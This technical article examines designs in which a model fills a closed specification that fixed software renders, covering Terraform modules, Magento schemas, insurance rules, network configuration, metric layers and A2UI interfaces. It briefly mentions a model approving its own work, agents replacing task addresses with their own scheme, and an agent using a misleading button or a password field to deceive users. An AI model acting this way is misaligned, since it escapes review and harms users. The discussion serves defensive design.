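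HashiCorp's service keeps the plan, policy results and approvals for every run for audit, whoever wrote the code. Approved modules mainly reduce how much people have to read. Someone who trusts the todos module has to check only four values, rather than understand fifty newly generated resources. This advantage may well grow as models improve, since they can produce code faster than people can read it. Morris, writing on Infrastructure as Code, also expects ready-made components to remain faster and more consistent even when models write working code at the first attempt.

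Better models weaken the case for restrictions that only prevent technical errors, such as a mask that blocks misspelled field names. The case for setting permissions, public access and the handling of production data in advance weakens much less. For a test system that holds no real data and will be deleted next week, the restrictions may already cause more trouble than they prevent.

### A reviewed route for exceptions

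Any fixed catalogue needs a way to handle requests outside it, and the system first has to recognise them. If the list of blueprints has no "none of these" option, the model will probably pick the nearest one, just as it picks Frankfurt when Stockholm isn't available. Once the system has detected an exception, it can send it to the least permissive design that will meet the need:

| What is missing | What happens next |
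|---|---|
| A value, such as Stockholm | Specialists check it and add it to the list |
| A combination of existing modules | The model connects them, and a registry-only policy checks the result |
| A kind of resource | The model drafts code in a test account, and a specialist reviews it |
| A clear idea of what the user wants | The user experiments in a separate account with no production data |

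The restricted todos service belongs in the second row if an access-list module exists and in the third if it doesn't. Either way, the new code should go in a separate file, so that the approved module can still receive corrections and the reviewer has to read only the new code. The reviewer should still look at the plan for the whole system, because a small addition can affect everything it connects to.

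The specification can record the exception, so that the next person to render the service doesn't lose it:

```json
{
  "blueprint": "aws-lambda-api",
  "service_name": "todos",
  "environment": "prod",
  "region": "eu-central-1",
  "size": "small",
  "exception": {
    "reason": "reachable only from the office network",
    "file": "office-only.tf",
    "approved_by": "network team",
    "review_on": "2027-06-01"
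  }
}
```

Ordinary software should write the `approved_by` field after a person approves the file, because a model that could fill it in could approve its own work. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't have permission to override mandatory policies. When the review date arrives, the system should send a reminder and leave the service running. UniSuper lost its private cloud because a date nobody had noticed triggered a deletion.

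Repeated exceptions show which modules to build next. If reviewing each access list takes three hours and building a module takes thirty, the module makes up for its building time after ten requests, or somewhat more with maintenance. The model's draft can be the starting point, but specialists still have to test it for users with different needs. IBM runs an open version of this process for its own cloud. It says anyone can propose a change to its Terraform modules, several engineers review the code before release, and AI assistants can then find the modules through a connector to the catalogue.

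Spacelift argues that people bypass a process that is too slow, which is probably true, although the claim helps to sell its product. If approval for an office-only service takes three weeks, somebody may set one up by hand in an afternoon, with no specification, plan or policy check. The team that runs the catalogue should therefore measure how long exception requests wait as well as how many it refuses.

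## In which other fields does the pattern work, and why?

The pattern is not specific to cloud infrastructure, and people have built similar systems for database schemas, insurance decisions, computer networks, business reports and user interfaces. How well it suits a field depends mostly on four conditions, and the infrastructure of the todos service meets all of them.

| Condition | In the todos service | What would break it |
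|---|---|---|
| The decisions form a small closed set | Three environments, three regions, three sizes and a short name | A field for a free description of what the service should do |
| Parts have fixed interfaces and don't change one another's behaviour | Attaching an access list leaves the database alone | Two modules that both set the API's access rules |
| Each specification has one acceptable rendering | The module settles everything the four values leave open | Code whose author still has to decide how the program behaves |
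| People need the same kind of product often | A company builds many small web services | A company builds one unusual system |

The to-do program that runs inside the service doesn't meet them, so its developers still have to write it.

### Database schemas for Magento

Magento is software for running online shops. Each of its components declares its database tables in an XML file called `db_schema.xml`. Chis (2026), in *Validating the BuildSpec Approach on Magento 2*, found to his surprise that he needed no model to write these files from a JSON specification. An automatically numbered column looks like this in the specification:

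```json
{"name": "entity_id", "type": "int", "unsigned": true, "identity": true}
```

and like this in the finished file:

```xml
<column xsi:type="int" name="entity_id" unsigned="true" identity="true"/>
```

Every attribute has exactly one place in the XML, so about 150 lines of Python do the whole conversion. The renderer was easy to write because Magento's makers had already fixed the set of possible decisions when they designed the file format.

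Chis converted the schema files of 43 of Magento's own components into specifications, generated the files again and compared them with the originals. All 43 matched, and together they contain 160 tables and 1,053 columns. This is good evidence that the specification can hold what real components contain, though he had found 85 such files and reports no results for the rest.

The extraction step performed much worse. Chis trained a small Qwen model on 33 examples and asked it for a component that records product warranties, with serial numbers, dates and a status. The model produced the right tables and linked them correctly, but gave them too few columns. The renderer turns such a specification into valid XML, but the shop then has no place to store a serial number. Chis gives no error rate for this step.

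### Laravel, where the code still has decisions in it

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Ontological Gap*, Chis (2026) had the same kind of model write PHP code for Laravel, a web application framework. The model wrote 26 files for three small applications, once from requests in English and once from JSON specifications. In both cases, the model produced the final code. With the specifications, the number of faults Chis had to fix by hand fell only from five to four.

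He argues that the kind of fault matters more than the number. Working from English, the model called a method that doesn't exist, used a link between tables that nobody had defined and left out one that the request had named. None of this happened with specifications. The four remaining faults were:

- a check for duplicate ISBNs, written in the wrong form
- code that saved a book without its author
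- a column that one specification called `year` and another `published_year`
- test data for a column that the database didn't have

Chis had to fix these four faults himself, so his compiler evidently missed them, although he describes the new faults as mechanical gaps that a compiler catches in under a millisecond. Losing a book's author also doesn't seem mechanical. The last two faults came from his own specifications and test setup. A program could have caught the mismatched year by comparing the specifications, much as his Magento compiler checks references between tables.

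Chis attributes the difference between the two cases to the many ways of writing a Laravel class, whose methods can, for example, appear in a different order. But a renderer could pick one order, as renderers for Terraform pick one way of dividing the code into files. The harder problem is behaviour that the specification leaves open. Suppose it requires every ISBN to be unique, and somebody corrects the title of an existing book. The check has to ignore that book's own record, or it will reject the edit because the ISBN is already taken. Two programs can both follow the words "must be unique" and treat this edit differently. So the condition of one acceptable rendering really means that all renderings of a specification must behave alike in every way the users care about.

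People can settle design questions in advance for the standard parts of a web application. Okono's *Why I stopped using LLMs to generate code* describes Archiet, a product in which a model turns a written description into a schema of data types, screens and business rules. Templates then produce the database, the login system and the programming interface. Okono sells Archiet and gives no figures for how often the model misreads a description. The approach is plausible for logins and database tables, which are much the same everywhere, but it can handle a shop's unusual rule for combining discounts only if the schema can express that rule.

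Designers can also make parts independent. *What You See Is What It Does* (2025) proposes building applications from self-contained "concepts", such as user profiles, and putting every connection between them into separate rules, such as one that creates a default profile whenever somebody registers. A language model wrote each concept for a sample application without seeing the others, and nearly all worked on the first attempt. The model still wrote the code, but the same division would let a renderer combine finished concepts safely.

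### An insurance decision that depends on one value

Trooskens and colleagues, whose experiments with function calls and invoices appear earlier, also print an example from health insurance. In prior authorization, a US insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The example concerns GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, the A1C value (a measure of average blood sugar), the body-mass index (BMI), and whether the treatments that the insurer wants tried first have failed. Fixed code then decides:

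$$\text{approve} = D \lor (B \ge 30 \land F),$$

where $D$ is the diabetes diagnosis, $B$ the BMI and $F$ the failure of earlier treatment.

This appears to meet every condition. It has four typed fields, each combination of values has one correct decision, and an insurer applies the rule thousands of times. But the fixed code applies the rule even when the field values are wrong, as these invented patients show.

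| What the chart contains | What the model writes | Right decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes, but the patient's mother has it; BMI 27 | Diabetes: true | Deny | Approve |
| Diabetes, mentioned only in an old letter; BMI 27 | Diabetes: false | Approve | Deny |
| No diabetes; BMI 34; earlier treatment failed | Treatment failed: false | Approve | Deny |
| No diabetes; BMI 27.0; earlier treatment failed | BMI: 270 | Deny | Approve |

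A patient whose diabetes field is true is approved for the drug whatever the other fields contain, and any other patient must qualify by weight. Both true and false are valid values, so schema validation can't catch a wrong one.

The specification lists a range check that would catch the BMI of 270, since it requires a value between 10 and 100, but the printed code omits it. The code instead checks the A1C value, which plays no part in the decision, and sends the case to a person if that value is implausible. The specification calls this field `current_a1c` but the code reads `a1c`, so the line will fail unless another part of the program renames the field.

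The listing may be a shortened illustration, but omissions like this are a risk in compiled AI, where a model writes the code from the specification. Someone has to confirm that the program includes every listed rule. A renderer that turns each listed rule into a line of code wouldn't skip one.

The true-or-false fields have no value for "not stated". If the diagnosis is in a different hospital's records, the model has to write `false`, and the patient gets a denial with the reason "Does not meet criteria". With a "not stated" value, the program could instead request the missing record from the doctor.

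The insurance example also lacks a safeguard that the todos service has. The colleague who asks for a service in Frankfurt can read the four values and correct them, but nobody who knows the patient takes part in the insurance example. Trooskens and colleagues did not measure how accurately a model extracts the patient's facts. An insurer would need to know that accuracy before relying on the rule, and ideally a clinician would confirm each denial against the chart.

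### Networks, where the parts depend on one another

Network engineers have worked with specifications for years. A program called a network synthesizer takes requirements, such as which machines must be able to reach each other, and calculates the settings for every device. The requirements usually have to be written in a special language that few people know, so a language model that translates them from English is an obvious addition.

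*NetConfEval* (Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2024) tested this translation with 3,200 requirements for a network of 33 routers. One example is "Traffic from s1 to h1 should travel across s2", where s1 and s2 are switches and h1 is a host computer. The model has to classify this as a "waypoint" requirement and put each name in the right place. GPT-4-Turbo translated batches of 20 simple requirements without an error, at about a tenth of the cost of sending them one at a time. The researchers generated the English sentences from fixed templates, so real engineers' requests would be harder, but the result is still impressive for a model that is now old. According to *NetConfEval accepted at CoNEXT 2024*, published by KTH, the university where most of the researchers worked, even small models can do this kind of translation.

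Writing the device settings directly was harder for GPT-4-Turbo. With the whole manual in the prompt, its settings loaded without errors in only one of five attempts for one small network and three of five for another. It did much better when it first chose the relevant section of the manual and read only that.

Current models configure networks better than earlier ones but are still unreliable. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let agents configure emulated networks, check the results and correct their mistakes. The best setup, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 85.2% of 480 tasks, and the small Qwen3-8B passed 4.6% or 9.4%, depending on whether it reasoned first. Some agents replaced the addresses in the task with a scheme of their own, perhaps because it was more familiar. A renderer that copies addresses from a specification can't do that. However, *NetConfArena* didn't test any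 synthesizers, and there is no known comparison of synthesizers and agents on the same tasks.

Networks seem to fail the condition that parts must not affect one another. *Robotron*, an account of Facebook's system for managing its networks, gives the example of a group of routers in which every router exchanges routes with every other. Both ends of each connection need an entry, so $n$ routers need

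$$n(n-1)$$

entries. Adding a 34th router to a group of 33 means writing 33 entries on the new router and one more on each of the others. A module that configured a single router would be wrong as soon as somebody added another.

The solution is to have the program render the whole network as one unit. When someone adds a router to the specification, the program recalculates every device. Meta does this with a system called Matryoshka. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka* that the system has been in production for more than six years and covers all of the company's nearly 900 data centre networks. The process they describe doesn't use a language model, so it is evidence only for the half of the pattern that comes after the specification is written. About 95.4% of the system's operations pass validation, so a deterministic program that has been used for years still produces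 something unacceptable in roughly one operation out of 22. Cai and colleagues also warn that a single bug can take down the entire fleet, which is why they built a framework of regression tests.

Requirements can conflict even when a program calculates all the settings. For example, one engineer might want traffic from s1 to reach h2 through s2, while another has forbidden s2 to reach h2. GPT-4 usually translated both without comment. Wang and colleagues suggest passing the finished specification to a solver, a program that can prove whether any network satisfies all the requirements at once. A solver can't help with requests that are merely ambiguous. Mondal and colleagues built their question-asking tool for those.

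### Questions about company data

Managers who want last month's revenue usually need somebody to write a database query in SQL. Language models can write the query, but they have to guess what the company means by revenue. A metric layer, also called a semantic layer, contains definitions that people have agreed on. With this layer, the model picks a metric, a period and a way to group the results, and a program writes the SQL.

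*GROUND* (2026) includes an example file for car dealerships that defines service revenue as labour plus parts, counts only completed repairs that customers paid for, and lists the ways users may group the result. The file also has an entry for customer lifetime value, which the company hasn't defined, with the note "Do not invent a formula." Like a "none of these" option in a list of blueprints, this entry lets the model decline instead of making up an answer.

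Database tables can affect one another in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose an insurance policy has two premium payments of \$500 each and three claims of \$200 each. A query that directly joins the payments to the claims pairs each payment with each claim, giving six rows. The premiums then add up to \$3,000 instead of \$1,000, and the claims to \$1,200 instead of \$600. The query runs without an error, and both totals look reasonable.

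Yi Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, built a compiler that prevents this by adding up each quantity separately before joining the results. The compiler also keeps track of roles. In the test database, the same table links a policy to its holder and to the agent who sold it, and only a two-letter code distinguishes the two. The model chooses a relationship by name, and the compiler adds the matching code.

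This system answered 37 of 38 questions about insurance data correctly in all three runs, compared with 21 when the same model wrote SQL from the table definitions. The difference in wrong answers may matter more to a company. Across 114 runs, the system gave no wrong answers and refused once, while the model writing SQL directly gave 29 wrong answers.

The comparison favours the compiler in several ways. The system received hand-written descriptions of what the data meant, which the model that wrote SQL did not have. Yi Ai also improved the compiler while looking at the benchmark's questions, and removed six of the original 44 questions after seeing the outputs. With those six included, the score was 38 to 22.

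A benchmark by dbt Labs, which sells the metric layer it tested, separates some of these effects. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) put 11 questions from the same insurance data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 20 times each.

| Questions | Model writes SQL | Model uses the metric layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer could express | 51–63% right | 100% right |
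| 3 that needed joins the layer didn't support | 70–100% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three prepared tables | 84–90% | 98–100% |

The zero is for questions outside the closed set. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) notes that the layer scores nothing on these whichever model uses it, while a model writing SQL at least attempts an answer. The last row shows that preparing the data also helped direct SQL a great deal, so much of the benefit comes from people deciding what the data means, however the query is written. The new tables were made to fit these 11 questions, so a real company's results would be lower until its tables covered its own common questions.

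Ganz and Perigaud's claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is true of the joins, but a model can still choose the wrong metric. In their preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.6 got only 87–88% of the answerable questions right through the layer.

Preparing the definitions may also come to take less work. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 right answers out of 220 on the same questions without hand-written definitions. His company sells the product, and the test has only 11 questions, all public. If the result holds up elsewhere, the pattern would be worthwhile for companies that ask each question less often.

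No catalogue of metrics is complete at the start. *CoeusBI* (2026) describes a system used by the Chinese company Baidu, in which experts regularly review failed queries and add calculated columns to handle them. The model can then use a complicated calculation as if it were an ordinary column. For instance, to compare a figure with the previous week's, it writes "-1 Week" in one field, and the compiler produces the nested query.

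Yi Ai recommends a compiler where definitions are stable and widely used, questions need complicated joins, and a plausible wrong answer would have serious consequences. For occasional simple questions, writing SQL directly with good descriptions of the data may be better.

### User interfaces from a catalogue

Chatbots increasingly answer with forms, charts and buttons as well as text. A model could write the code for these, but running code from a remote agent is a security risk for the application. With A2UI, Google's open format for such interfaces, the agent sends a description instead. *Introducing A2UI* explains that the application keeps a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the agent can request only items from it. In one demonstration, a customer of a landscaping company uploads a photo of a garden, and the agent assembles a form with questions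 suited to that garden.

The basic catalogue has 18 components, according to Google's *Frontend Experiences with ADK and A2UI*. Companies can also supply their own. A2UI's documentation gives the example of a flight card that must have a flight number, can show a fare and buttons, and accepts only fields that the catalogue defines. Some tools have the model write an even shorter description. In Genkit's *Generative UI (A2UI)*, the model writes `root = Text("Sunny, 18C")`, and software expands this into the full message.

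A2UI's components have fixed interfaces, and most companies already own a set of them, so they have few new "modules" to build. The model has more freedom than in the todos service because it can arrange the components in any number of ways. This makes A2UI closer to a model that connects approved modules than to one that fills in a blueprint. The format also deliberately allows different renderings, so a button may look different on a phone and a web page as long as it does the same thing.

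A screen made only of approved parts can still mislead. An agent could label a button "Cancel" when it confirms an order, and every field would be valid. The A2UI format keeps out malicious code, but an agent can still use an approved text field labeled "Password" to collect a password from a trusting user. Google Cloud claims that a remote agent can't steal credentials through an A2UI component, but that holds only if the application blocks such requests.

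No known measurements show how often agents assemble the right interface. The format is also still changing. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) calls version 1.0 current, while the project's repository describes it as a release candidate and the whole project as an early preview. Mistakes usually do little harm, though, because the user sees a missing field at once and can ask for it.

### Work that doesn't fit

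Designing a new algorithm doesn't meet the conditions, because the decisions that matter are the algorithm's steps, and nobody has listed them yet. A specification detailed enough to determine every step would be the algorithm in another notation, and would take just as much thought to write.

In Wang and colleagues' work on routing, GPT-4-Turbo couldn't work out the shortest paths through a network of ten devices by itself, so the researchers had it write a program to do so and tested the program on known cases. The model often needed several attempts, and the smaller models they tried never succeeded. Once a program passed, they saved it and reused it for later requests. When an engineer wanted some traffic to avoid certain switches, the researchers added an "avoidance" field to the specification and had the model extend the program. The new algorithm then became part of the renderer, so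 the open-ended work was needed only once.

Tasks in which each step depends on what the last one revealed don't fit the pattern either. Someone tracing a network failure can't fill in a form for the repair before finding the fault. Trooskens and colleagues recommend agents for work where the procedure has to be discovered along the way.

One-off designs can meet every condition except repeated need. Meta's 900 networks follow 18 designs, an average of 50 networks each, so it is worth months of engineers' work to prepare a new design. A company with a single unusual network would have to do the same preparation for a generator it would use only once. It would do better to let a model draft the configuration and have its engineers spend their time testing it.
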